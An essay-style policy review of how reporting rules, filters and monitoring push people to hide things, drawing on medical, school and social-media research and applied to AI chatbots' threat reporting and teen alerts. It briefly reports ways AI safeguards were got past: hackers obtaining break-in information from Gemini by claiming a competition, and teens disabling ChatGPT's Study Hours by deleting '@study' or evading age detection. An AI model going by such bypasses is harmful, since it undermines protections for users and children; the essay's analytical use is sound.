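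A legal threshold for reporting users to police might have made no difference at Tumbler Ridge. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". She told 620 CKRM that a narrower law that protected privacy would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. Under that policy, reviewers looked at the account and decided not to call the police.

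The bill could still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which ones pass.

One provision already in the bill would require a chatbot to break off immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. That could be the quickest way for someone in distress to get help. But because the interruption would come straight after the sentence that caused it, a person planning an attack would learn what not to type, much as the hackers did when Gemini refused them.

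## Reporting laws, drug use and what patients tell doctors

Doctors and therapists worked under reporting rules for decades before people began confiding in chatbots, so researchers have had time to study how patients behave when an honest answer can lead to a police inquiry, a child-welfare investigation or a stay on a locked ward.

Many of these researchers favour harm reduction, which tries to lower the damage a behaviour does without first requiring the person to stop. A clinic might give a heroin user clean needles and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, whether or not the person plans to quit. It can only help this way if people admit that they use heroin. The National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Training Guide* applies the argument to pregnancy. Many people quit or cut back while pregnant, but some who want to stop can't, and people stay away from places where they don't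 feel welcome.

The approach is harder to defend when a behaviour endangers someone else. An adult who injects heroin mostly risks their own life, but drug use in pregnancy can affect the child, and a violent patient may threaten other people. Lawmakers have often required someone to report such dangers.

### Drug use in pregnancy

According to *Addressing the needs of infants with prenatal substance exposure*, 24 US states and the District of Columbia handle drug use in pregnancy under civil child-welfare law, and a similar number require health workers to report suspected use. A woman can lose custody of her child. Supporters of these laws can argue that this threat gives her a strong reason to stop using drugs, and that the child has no other protection.

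In *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use*, Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019) tested whether such laws reduce neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal some newborns go through after exposure to opioids in the womb. They used hospital records of almost 4.6 million births in eight states between 2003 and 2014. They separated punitive laws, which treat drug use in pregnancy as a crime, child abuse or grounds for civil commitment, from laws that only require professionals to report it. They compared the change in the syndrome's rate in each state that passed a law with the change over the same years in states that did not.

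Without a punitive law, about 46 of every 10,000 newborns had withdrawal. Adjusted for differences such as insurance and local unemployment, the figure was 57 in the first full year after a state passed such a law and 60 in later years. Laws that only required reports had no statistically significant effect. But that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one under punitive laws, so it doesn't show that reporting is harmless.

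Kentucky and Nevada supplied almost 60 per cent of the withdrawal cases, so events in one or two states could have swayed the result. Doctors may also look harder for withdrawal once a state has passed a punitive law, although Faherty and colleagues argued that reporting laws should then have produced a similar rise. Withdrawal is an imperfect measure of harm because the medicines used to treat opioid addiction can also cause it. The hospital records don't include what the mothers told anyone or hid.

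For *Complex Calculations*, Roberts and Pies (2010) spoke to women in 20 interviews and two focus groups. According to *A Rapid Review of Perinatal Healthcare Experiences of Women*, most feared that going to prenatal appointments while using drugs would lead to a report and the loss of their children. This fear kept some women away, but a few went anyway because they put the baby's health first and thought that attending would improve their chances of keeping the child.

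The review also covers women who hid the pregnancy itself by isolating themselves and avoiding doctors, and women who went to appointments but left out part of their history. But some mothers saw child protection as a path to recovery, because the state would look after their children while they got better. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* describes an obstacle besides the law: obstetricians who are uneasy about addiction and addiction specialists who are uneasy about pregnancy, which leaves some women without proper care from either.

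A woman who avoids medical appointments to hide her drug use also misses the chance to have other conditions found. *Gaps in the congenital syphilis prevention cascade* reports that, according to health workers and focus groups in Kern County, California, pregnant women who used drugs commonly skipped appointments to avoid tests that could expose them. They therefore missed screening for syphilis, a treatable infection that can pass to the baby.

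Later state-level studies agree more about what punitive laws fail to achieve than about the harm they do. *State Policies That Treat Prenatal Substance Use As Child Abuse Or Neglect* found no evidence that such laws reduced newborn withdrawal or mothers' exposure to narcotics at birth, but some evidence that they deterred women from seeking drug treatment. *Prenatal substance use policies and newborn health* (Meinhofer, Witman and colleagues, 2022) compared punitive laws with laws that give pregnant women priority for treatment. According to Evidence for Action's summary, punitive laws raised newborn withdrawal by 10 to 18 per cent and lowered prenatal care by 0.03 to 0.04 per cent. Under the priority-treatment laws, premature births and low-birth-weight births each fell by 2 per cent.

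Missed prenatal care could explain at most part of the increase in newborn withdrawal, because the fall in care was so small. If 46 newborns in 10,000 have withdrawal to begin with, an increase of 10 to 18 per cent is about five to eight more. A fall of 0.04 per cent in the number of women getting care is at most four women in 10,000. The rest of the increase might come from women who attended but hid their drug use, from women who avoided drug treatment, or from something unrelated to the law.

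Punitive laws may also uncover more cases. JTG Foundation's *States’ substance-use policies linked with reports of infant maltreatment* summarises research in which reports of infant maltreatment rose by 19 per cent after states adopted such laws, and substantiated reports against mothers rose by 38 per cent. These increases could reflect better detection. They could also reflect a change in definition, because if a law counts drug use in pregnancy as maltreatment, evidence that was previously insufficient can substantiate a report, even if no more drug users are discovered.

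Research on alcohol is just as mixed. Subbaraman and Roberts, whose work Vox (2019) reported, found harm from state policies on drinking in pregnancy, and thought one reason was that the policies discouraged women from seeking prenatal care. However, *Association of Pregnancy-Specific Alcohol Policies With Infant Morbidities and Maltreatment* found that laws that class drinking in pregnancy as child abuse or require reports to child protection were linked to neither more nor less harm to infants. It linked two policies that look milder, compulsory warning signs and reports meant to lead to assessment or treatment, to worse outcomes on some measures. Policies described as supportive evidently aren't always so, and women may fear being reported whatever the purpose.

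### The therapist's duty to warn

In 1974 the California Supreme Court gave therapists a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. Its second decision in the same case, the 1976 Tarasoff ruling, replaced this with a wider duty to protect the victim, which a therapist could meet by warning the victim, telling the police or putting the patient in hospital. *Back to the Past in California* explains that people often mistake the duty to protect for a duty to warn, and that California itself returned to a duty to warn for a time before new legislation restored the duty to protect. The difference matters for candour because a therapist has to break a confidence to warn someone, but may not have to if they protect the victim by treating the patient more closely.

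Other states then adopted similar duties, some mandatory and some discretionary. Critics predicted from the start that patients would stop discussing violence and that therapists would turn away anyone who might get them sued. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists noticed that patients were more reluctant to discuss violence, and a 1993 survey in which 60 per cent did. Edwards notes that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, since the rule increased their liability. They also cannot easily know what patients leave out.

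Edwards, an economist, looked for the effect in homicide statistics instead. The study began as part of a doctoral thesis and later appeared as *Doing Their Duty* (2014). It covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1981 to 2003, and its basic model is

ln(h) = αm + βd + γX + s + y + e

Here h is the homicide rate in one state in one year. m equals 1 if the state then had a mandatory duty, and d equals 1 if it had a discretionary one. X stands for other influences, such as unemployment, police spending and other crime. s and y account for fixed differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year, and e is the error. The coefficient α therefore measures how a state's homicide rate changed after it imposed the duty, allowing for the national trend.

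In the thesis, α is 0.058, an increase in homicides of about 6 per cent. Its standard error is 0.030, so the 95 per cent range runs from roughly zero to 12 per cent. If each law counts only from its first full year, α is 0.045. Edwards sums this up as 5 per cent, or about four more homicides a year for every million people.

Because the duty applies only to identifiable victims, it should mainly affect killings between people who know each other. The estimated increase in these killings is about 13 per cent, which fits the theory well. Edwards also found no consistent effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, which suggests that the laws did not simply coincide with a general rise in crime. α is a net figure, so if warnings saved some victims, the laws must have led to more deaths among other victims than α indicates.

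Even so, 5 per cent of all homicides is a suspiciously large effect. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share were similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by about half to increase the total by 5 per cent. Edwards replies that the laws could also affect people who avoid treatment because of them, which would spread the increase over a larger group, but the effect on that group would still have to be substantial.

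Another weakness is that many states adopted the duty in the second half of the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in American cities. Edwards tried to allow for this with data on cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but conceded that good national measures of crack use are scarce.

The thesis also contains results that don't fit. In four states where the courts had only hinted that they would impose a duty, killings by people who knew the victim fell by about 16 per cent. Edwards used manslaughter as a check, since an unplanned death shouldn't depend on what a patient tells a therapist. But nearly every figure in one of the two manslaughter tables is identical to the main homicide results, apparently because of a copying error, and the other table is too imprecise to rule out a 5 per cent rise.

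Edwards did not test whether patients said less or therapists avoided risky patients. The estimated effect of the discretionary laws was close to zero, although anything from a 10 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise is consistent with the data. Patients risk exposure under both kinds of law, but therapists risk a lawsuit for staying silent mainly under the mandatory kind. If the two kinds of law do differ in their effects, therapists avoiding risky patients seems a more likely explanation than patients saying less.

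OpenAI's referrals are closer to discretionary reporting, since no US law requires them. If courts made them compulsory, AI companies might copy the cautious therapists and have their chatbots end any conversation that touches on violence. Lior proposes a narrower duty that would give companies less reason to do this, because it would apply only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case.

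### Hidden suicidal thoughts

Researchers can get closer to what individual patients hold back, which homicide rates can't show, by asking the same person about suicidal thoughts twice in different ways. In one study that Psychiatric News describes in *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, nearly 60 per cent of people who had reported such thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but that seems unlikely to explain so many denials. In a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, 39 per cent had never told that professional about them, according to Life in Mind.

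Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, collected short written answers from 66 psychotherapy clients about why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all a forced stay in hospital. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half wrote that they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or controlled.

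Many of them thought that even mild suicidal thoughts would get them locked up. Blanchard and Farber concluded that clients weigh the risks of honesty but may overestimate the consequences. In terms of the earlier model, people respond to the penalty they imagine. A therapist who would never commit a patient for a passing thought gets no benefit from that restraint unless the patient knows about it.

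The survey can't show how much more honest clients would be if the penalty were lighter. All 66 participants had hidden their thoughts, so the survey had no comparison group of clients who spoke up despite the same risk of being hospitalized. And people are poor judges of what they would do under different rules. But fear of what would happen after disclosure was also one reason for staying silent in a study of patients who had attempted suicide, reported in Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

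Patients sometimes disclose only part of the truth. One woman interviewed for *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist that she had such thoughts but not that she was close to acting on them. She was candid up to the point where she expected the therapist to step in, which meant leaving out the most important fact. Because a partial answer like this looks honest, it may reassure a therapist more than if the patient had said nothing.

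Patients also pick up ideas about the penalty for disclosure from each other. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, about a third of the videos presented disclosure as leading to punishment, and nine described a hospital stay after an honest answer. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student who had moved to another state held back from a university counsellor simply because they did not know the new state's reporting laws.

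Some clinicians try to correct such beliefs before asking about suicide. Those interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, who treat people connected with the military, tell clients at the start that suicidal thoughts alone won't put them in hospital. They also promise to talk with clients before making any decision to hospitalize them. The clinicians find this useful, but the study didn't measure whether their clients became more open.

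Some patients will hide suicidal intent even when reassured. *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) describes a suicide note its author wrote at 25, which told the author's parents that the secrecy was deliberate, so that nobody would feel they should have prevented the death. That secrecy wasn't caused by a reporting rule. For patients who are determined to die, a forced hospital stay may be the only thing that keeps them alive long enough to change their minds. This is the best argument for keeping the power to hospitalize patients against their will, even though it makes others hide their intent.

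### Calling for help at an overdose

Good Samaritan laws are meant to restore candour by removing a penalty. When someone overdoses, the people nearby often use drugs too, and a call to emergency services can bring the police. The laws give callers some protection from prosecution for possessing drugs. By July 2018, 46 US states had one, according to *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*. Canada's law, in force since May 2017, protects people from arrest for possessing drugs for personal use.

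Moallef, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services*, examined whether drug users in Vancouver changed how often they called for help at an overdose after the law. They used interviews with 540 drug users who had recently seen an overdose and had not left the call to somebody else. The share who had called was 53 per cent in May 2016, a year before the law, and 56 per cent in June 2018, a year after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

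One explanation is that few people understood the law. The researchers described three situations and asked in which of them the police could legally arrest a caller. Only 29 per cent of those interviewed after the law got all three right. Of the 81 people who did, 51 (63 per cent) had called at the last overdose they saw, compared with 52 per cent of the other 197. That gap could be due to chance, and some people may have learned about the law from the ambulance crew after calling.

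Another explanation is that the law removed only some of the penalties people feared. It doesn't cover dealing, which a quarter of the participants had recently been involved in, and it doesn't bind landlords. The odds of calling were about half as high for people who lived in single-room hotels, where evictions are common, as for people in other housing. American laws also have gaps. In Ohio, a caller may have to get a referral to drug treatment within 30 days and prove it, can use the protection only twice, and has none while on probation or parole, according to *It's a last straw situation*.

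The Vancouver study also has weaknesses. The interviewers stopped asking about overdoses for two years around the change, so Moallef and colleagues could not see what happened when the law was new. Police stepped up patrols in the main drug-using neighbourhood in January 2018, which may have cancelled out some of the law's benefit. Vancouver's police also already had a policy of staying away from most overdoses, so callers there may have had less to fear even before the law.

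In *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance*, a survey in Indiana, people who knew about the legal protection were more likely to have called for help, but the comparison rests on 75 people and barely reached statistical significance. The figures are much higher when people are asked what they would do. In *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*, 90 per cent of people said they would call after learning about Canada's law. In *Factors associated with knowledge of a Good Samaritan Law among young adults*, 95.5 per cent of young people in Rhode Island who misused prescription opioids said they would call, although fewer than half had heard of their state's law. In Vancouver, only half actually called, which is a reason not to judge any policy by what people say they would do.

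The evidence on deaths is mixed, and some studies have found no significant effect. Death counts are hard to interpret because fentanyl spread through the drug supply while many of these laws were being introduced. In British Columbia, overdose deaths rose from 369 in 2014 to 1,550 in 2018. A law that persuaded a few more people to call for help could have saved lives, but the effect could be too small to detect during such a large increase.

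### Patients and chatbot users

In the model near the start, a person conceals when (p0 − p1)(b + S) is greater than c. For a patient, c is usually high, because a doctor who doesn't know about a drug habit gives worse care. Patients still hide things because S can be very large. If hiding cuts a pregnant woman's chance of being reported from 10 to 5 per cent, and losing her child counts as a loss of 1,000, she gains by hiding as long as the loss from worse care is less than 50.

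A chatbot user may face a smaller penalty than a patient does and find it easier to hide their intent. Lighter penalties should therefore increase honesty more among patients than among chatbot users.

Patients also come back for prescriptions and appointments, which gives a doctor time to earn their trust and notice what they left out. A urine test or a newborn in withdrawal can expose a hidden drug habit. A person planning an attack may want a single piece of information from an AI and never return, and the company may have only the text to go on. Doctors have a duty to care for whoever turns up, whereas an AI company can close an account and have no further duty to that person.

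Harm reduction works because most patients want less harm for themselves and their children, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants to poison a relative. But many people whose messages worry a chatbot company are much more like patients than attackers. Speaking of Suicide discusses a parent's essay about what a daughter told ChatGPT before she took her own life. For users like her, the medical evidence applies fairly directly. Before the subject comes up, a service could tell them what will and won't lead it to contact someone. That promise would have to cover the consequences they fear most, but a company can't promise what a parent or a court will do.

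A narrower form of protection might work for violence too. Good Samaritan laws excuse people who call for help, much as aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes. An AI company could promise not to ban a user who admits to wanting to hurt someone and asks for help to stop, while keeping the right to alert the police if the danger looked imminent. Attackers could fake such a confession, but they would gain little because the AI would respond with something like a counsellor's phone number. The hackers who told Gemini they were in a competition got information they could use in a break-in.

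## School web filters and the monitoring of pupils

Many schools run both web filters and monitoring software on pupils' devices. A filter blocks pages, which pupils notice at once. Monitoring software scans what pupils write, search for and look at, and alerts school staff or sometimes the police. A pupil may notice nothing until an adult brings it up. The filter therefore resembles a chatbot's refusal, while monitoring is more like the flags and referrals that AI companies use.

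### Getting round the filter

A school chooses what to block, such as pornography or social media, and the filter checks each page against those choices. The filter may cover school laptops, pupils' own devices on the school network and any device logged in to a school account. When 15-year-old Aleeza Siddique tried to open the website of Telemundo, a Spanish-language broadcaster, she saw a padlock and a message that her administrator had blocked the site, with no reason given (KPBS, 2025).

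The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, regularly surveys American schools about such software. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports CDT's surveys of 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 and 1,006 teachers in the summer of 2024. Among the students, 62 per cent reported using workarounds to avoid the filter, although it is unclear from the report exactly which students that percentage covers. Seventy-five per cent of the teachers said students used workarounds, but a teacher who had caught only one pupil could answer yes.

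Wrongful blocking gives pupils an honest reason to evade filters. About 70 per cent of both students and teachers said a filter had blocked something a student needed for an assignment, and 46 per cent of students said a filter had interfered with an assignment at least three times in one school year. If the 62 per cent who used a workaround come from the same group of students, at least three in ten had both lost access to something they needed and used a workaround. That doesn't show that the blocked assignments led to the workarounds, because plenty of students would also want to reach social media for fun, and 73 per cent of teachers said their school blocked it.

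Still, a pupil who learns a workaround to finish a history essay can use it the next day for anything else. In the earlier model, concealment takes the same effort, c, each time. With a filter, most of the effort is probably in learning the workaround, so each wrongly blocked page may make later evasion easier.

*Out of Step* does not break down the methods or report where students learned them. Friends are a likely source, and trial and error is also easy because the block page shows a pupil immediately whether an attempt has worked. A workaround does not always hide the pupil's activity, since some monitoring software can capture the contents of a screen and may record a page that the filter failed to stop. The software cannot monitor a personal phone that uses mobile data and has no school software or account on it.

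Elizabeth Laird of CDT told KPBS that the teachers' figure raises the question of whether filters do more harm than good. The survey can't settle that because it covers older students, and a filter that a determined 16-year-old can get around in a minute may still keep a 12-year-old from opening something by accident. About four in five parents and students agreed that schools should block explicit material.

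### Home filters and sexual material

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash used two surveys of families to test whether filters reduce what children see, which is a separate question from whether children get round them. Parents reported whether they used a filter, and their children reported privately whether they had recently seen any of four kinds of sexual material online.

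The first survey, from 2010, provided 13,176 usable pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, nearly all from EU countries. About 23 per cent of children without a filter had seen sexual material in the past year, compared with 16 per cent of those with one. The researchers converted such gaps into the number of households that would have to install a filter to protect one more child:

households needed = 1 ÷ (risk without filter − risk with filter)

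Przybylski and Nash estimated how many households would need to use a filter to prevent one young person from seeing sexual material online. The number was 15 for sexual material of any kind, and for particular kinds it ranged from 17 (nudity) to 77 (violent pornography). They had decided that a filter would be practically useful only if the number was below ten. Filtering accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in what children saw.

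Even this small benefit probably overstates what filters do, because the comparison does not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds used filters about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds saw far less sexual material (7.5 per cent, against 35.4). If the six age groups were the same size and filters had no effect, these age differences would still produce a gap of about 3 points, almost half the gap in the survey.

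The second survey covered 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. About 39 per cent of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. Przybylski and Nash called this conclusive, which is a little strong, because a sample this size can rule out the 10-point reduction they had set as their standard but not a 5-point reduction.

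In homes with filters, 14 per cent of teenagers had seen violent pornography, compared with 7 per cent in homes without. Some parents may have switched on a filter after finding out what their child had been watching, so the difference does not show that filters drive teenagers to worse material.

Neither survey recorded whether children evaded the filter. A filter can also fail because it misses a new site or because a friend shows a child something on a phone, so the results show weak protection but not that concealment caused it. In an earlier paper, the same researchers worried that young people might censor themselves because they expected to be blocked. Medical Xpress (2017) reported their concern that filters could obstruct searches about health, drugs, relationships and identity, disproportionately affecting gay and transgender teenagers.

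### Software that reads what pupils write

O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to schools. Twelve described watching pupils around the clock, and ten used AI to flag activity automatically. Only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. Two offered to have their own staff respond to crises, and those staff could contact the police at their discretion.

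*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) describes CDT's most recent survey, which covers the 2024–25 school year. Eighty-nine per cent of teachers and 87 per cent of students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents said so. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39 per cent said it continued outside school hours and 29 per cent said it extended to students' personal devices.

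Most pupils know they may be monitored, but they seldom know what would trigger an alert. Unlike a blocked page or a refusal, monitoring gives them no instant feedback, so the safe course is to avoid whole subjects.

Students' answers in CDT's 2022 survey fit this. About half agreed that they kept their real opinions to themselves because the school might be watching, according to Education Week (2022), and about 80 per cent said they were more careful. Schools may welcome some of that care, such as when a student stops typing jokes about shooting people, but a student who stopped searching for help with depression, and was worse off for it, could give the same answer. The survey also had no comparison group of unmonitored students, who might hold back online for other reasons. *Hand in Hand* reports how comfortable students are with monitoring, but not how many withhold their thoughts.

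Monitoring can reach very private writing. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, discusses *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, in which a school punished a student over an email draft written off campus. A draft is closer to a diary entry than to a threat because its author may never send it, though an attacker's plans might also appear first in a draft. Pupils who hear of such a punishment have good reason to keep private writing off any account the school can read.

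A pupil with a phone can easily move a worrying conversation there, but not all pupils have that option. O'Daffer and Bloss concluded that students whose only device comes from the school face heavier surveillance. The software will therefore capture more of poorer pupils' activity, though they are not necessarily more dangerous.

Schools also use the software for purposes other than safety. In *Out of Step*, 37 per cent of teachers said their school used it to detect students who cheat with AI. In the 2022 survey, 13 per cent of students at monitored schools said the software had revealed that they, or another student they knew, were gay, bisexual or transgender. A student who fears being outed has a reason to hide their activity even if none of it is dangerous.

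### Discipline, police and help

In 2022, 78 per cent of teachers at monitored schools told CDT that the software had helped identify students for discipline, and 54 per cent said the school had used it to put students in touch with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. Defenders of monitoring can fairly cite the second figure, because a pupil who is too ashamed to ask for help might get it because of a search. Laird and colleagues found in 2025 that students still reported adults approaching a pupil out of concern for their mental health.

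What happened afterwards is mostly unknown. The surveys count a meeting with a counsellor the same way whether it saved a life or followed from a misread song lyric. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the products work. Lightspeed, which sells such products, told Teen Vogue that monitoring school devices is both right and required by federal law. Its statement, which the Knight Institute reproduces, gives no evidence about outcomes.

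Punishment remains common. In the two most recent surveys, between 39 and 51 per cent of students and teachers at schools that use monitoring software said a student had got into trouble over something the software detected. Police contact has become less common. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 44 per cent of teachers reported that police had contacted a student because of monitoring, and by 2024–25 fewer than three in ten did. These figures are shares of people who know of at least one case, so in a school of 1,000 pupils, one visit from an officer could lead every teacher to answer yes.

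According to the slides for CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), students' discomfort with monitoring grew between 2023 and 2024 even though reports to the police declined. If pupils are like the therapy clients who feared hospital, a school that quietly stops calling the police will not make them much more candid until they hear about the change.

*Hand in Hand* also contains some of the best support for severe penalties. It asked students what would stop their peers from sharing deepfake nudes, which are fake sexual images of real people. Eighty per cent thought criminal penalties would be effective, 77 per cent expulsion and 75 per cent telling the parents. Only 46 per cent thought detention would be effective and 45 per cent a one- or two-day suspension, compared with 65 per cent for compulsory counselling. This resembles the earlier model, in which moderate penalties were the least useful. But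 the students were predicting other people's behaviour, and the question did not cover whether someone afraid of expulsion would stop making the images or just share them in a more private group.

### Phone bans and national age limits

A ban on a whole device is harder to evade than a list of forbidden pages, and more pupils support one than might be expected. According to survey figures in the Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026), 80 per cent of American high-school students attend a school with a phone ban, and 64 per cent support a ban during lessons, though most oppose one that lasts all day. In the report's interviews with 61 people aged 14 to 22, some said that pupils now talked to each other more and made new friends. Others described an enforcement "arms race" that can weaken trust between pupils and staff and lead to harsher punishments. The interviews can't show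 how common either experience is.

Two countries have recently imposed age limits on a much larger scale. In July 2025 the UK began to require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Many people responded by installing a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported later that year that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to over 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. It also reported that visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in the first three months.

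If the checks caused the whole increase in VPN use, about two-thirds of the extra users had stopped using one within a few months. Some may have lost interest in pornography, and others may have decided to prove their age. The figures do not separate children from adults who didn't want to hand over identification. The fall in visits also doesn't measure how many people gave up, because a British visitor with a VPN can look like a foreign one.

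Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The law penalises companies, not children, so a child who evades it risks little more than losing another account. In January 2026, Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure reflects a great deal of enforcement, but it does not measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have held several accounts, some of them abandoned, and may have opened a new one with a false birth date. Researchers would have to ask the same children about their social media use before and after the law took effect, preferably without their parents present, to distinguish those who stopped from those who evaded it.

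### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

False birth dates are also a problem for chatbots. OpenAI introduced its notices to parents with linked accounts in September 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17, and added notifications about eating disorders.

Such an alert might save a teenager whose parents suspect nothing. But the teenager might then stop confiding in the AI, knowing that it can alert their parents. Many teenagers could lose a source of support this way. In CDT's 2025 survey, 38 per cent of students agreed that talking to AI was easier than talking to their parents, and 42 per cent said that they or a friend had used it for mental health support.

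The first independent tests suggest that the alerts often fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the August launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children's use of technology, and takes some of its funding from AI companies. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. Fowler's account from inside the same project, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), adds that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. In one, the tester wrote about needing a plan "to end it".

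The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count for a smaller set of prompts. Neither count can be used to calculate a false negative rate, because not every prompt called for an alert. OpenAI disputed the findings. It also disclosed after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. That delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler reports failures well beyond that period.

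The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of a single message. Such a design is defensible, since one dark remark is weak evidence and a false alarm can do harm at home. But it would miss a teenager's first disclosure, which may be their most honest. Users could also defeat it, accidentally or deliberately, by opening a new account with no history. OpenAI's reviewers faced the same difficulty with the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

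A teenager who wants to avoid the alerts could register as an adult. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from signs such as conversation topics and hours of activity, and switch the account to the teenage version. The institute's staff tested this for a week by sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, including references to puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The system might have identified the users as teenagers in a second week, but a crisis can be over by then.

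Some of the other controls were even easier to bypass. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a pupil through homework instead of just giving the answer. Fowler found that deleting the prefix "@study" from a message turned this off. A teenager who discovers this learns, when nothing dangerous is at stake, that the parental settings are easy to get around.

These tests show that teenagers could move to an unlinked account to avoid alerts, but no published figures seem to show how many have done so, or whether those with linked accounts confide less. As long as alerts rarely arrive, few teenagers will have learned to hide from having one sent about them. If OpenAI makes the alerts more reliable, more parents will learn of a crisis in time, but more teenagers will also find out which of their messages triggered an alert.

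Teenagers can also get help without an alert. After the August launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged testers to talk to a trusted adult, which leaves the decision with the teenager and gives them nothing to evade. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent.

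## Bans and warnings on social media and search sites

In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and showed a warning before the results for others. A hashtag is a label that groups posts on one subject, so a user who wanted to keep sharing the same pictures only had to find another label.

### Misspelled hashtags

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 in communities that treated eating disorders as an acceptable way of life. Many users got around Instagram's restrictions on tags by changing a few letters, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap". The spellings grew more elaborate over time. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports an average of about 40 variants for each restricted tag.

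People who used the altered tags also seemed more committed. Their participation in their communities and support for disordered eating were 15 to 30 per cent higher, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide in their posts more often than the larger community did.

These differences don't prove that the limits made anyone more ill. People with a passing interest may have given up when a search came back empty, while the most unwell learned the new spellings. Instagram was also growing fast, so a post in 2014 could attract more likes than one in 2011 regardless of its tag. The limits probably did lead to the variants themselves, because few people would need a misspelled tag if the ordinary one still worked.

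A moderator who searched for an original tag would now miss posts under dozens of other spellings. A broader rule that catches anything containing "ana", short for anorexia, also catches people called Ana. Charities and worried friends have fewer tools than a moderator, and might think an empty results page means the posts are gone.

Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations on the results page. Another idea was to have the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Neither would stop a determined user, but people would keep using words that helpers know.

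A moderator who learns a misspelling such as "thyghgapp" can still use it to find people, because hardly anyone types it by accident. A copied jailbreak gives its user away in the same way. Gerrard (2018), in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, found that users later stopped adding hashtags or any other written clue to what a post was about, which removes this advantage. Newcomers can't easily find such a post, which is a real benefit of the limits, but a moderator or helper has to judge the picture alone.

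Leaving these communities alone can also do harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, let users form closed circles that amplified praise of anorexia. The three sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one of them imposed or lifted a ban on certain words.

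### Reddit closes two forums

In 2015 Reddit closed several entire forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, where members mocked pictures of fat people, and a forum devoted to racist abuse of Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked everyone who had posted at least five times in either of these two forums. They matched each person with a user of similar forums whose account had a similar age, number of posts and score from other users.

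| | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors tracked | 22,211 | 3,347 |
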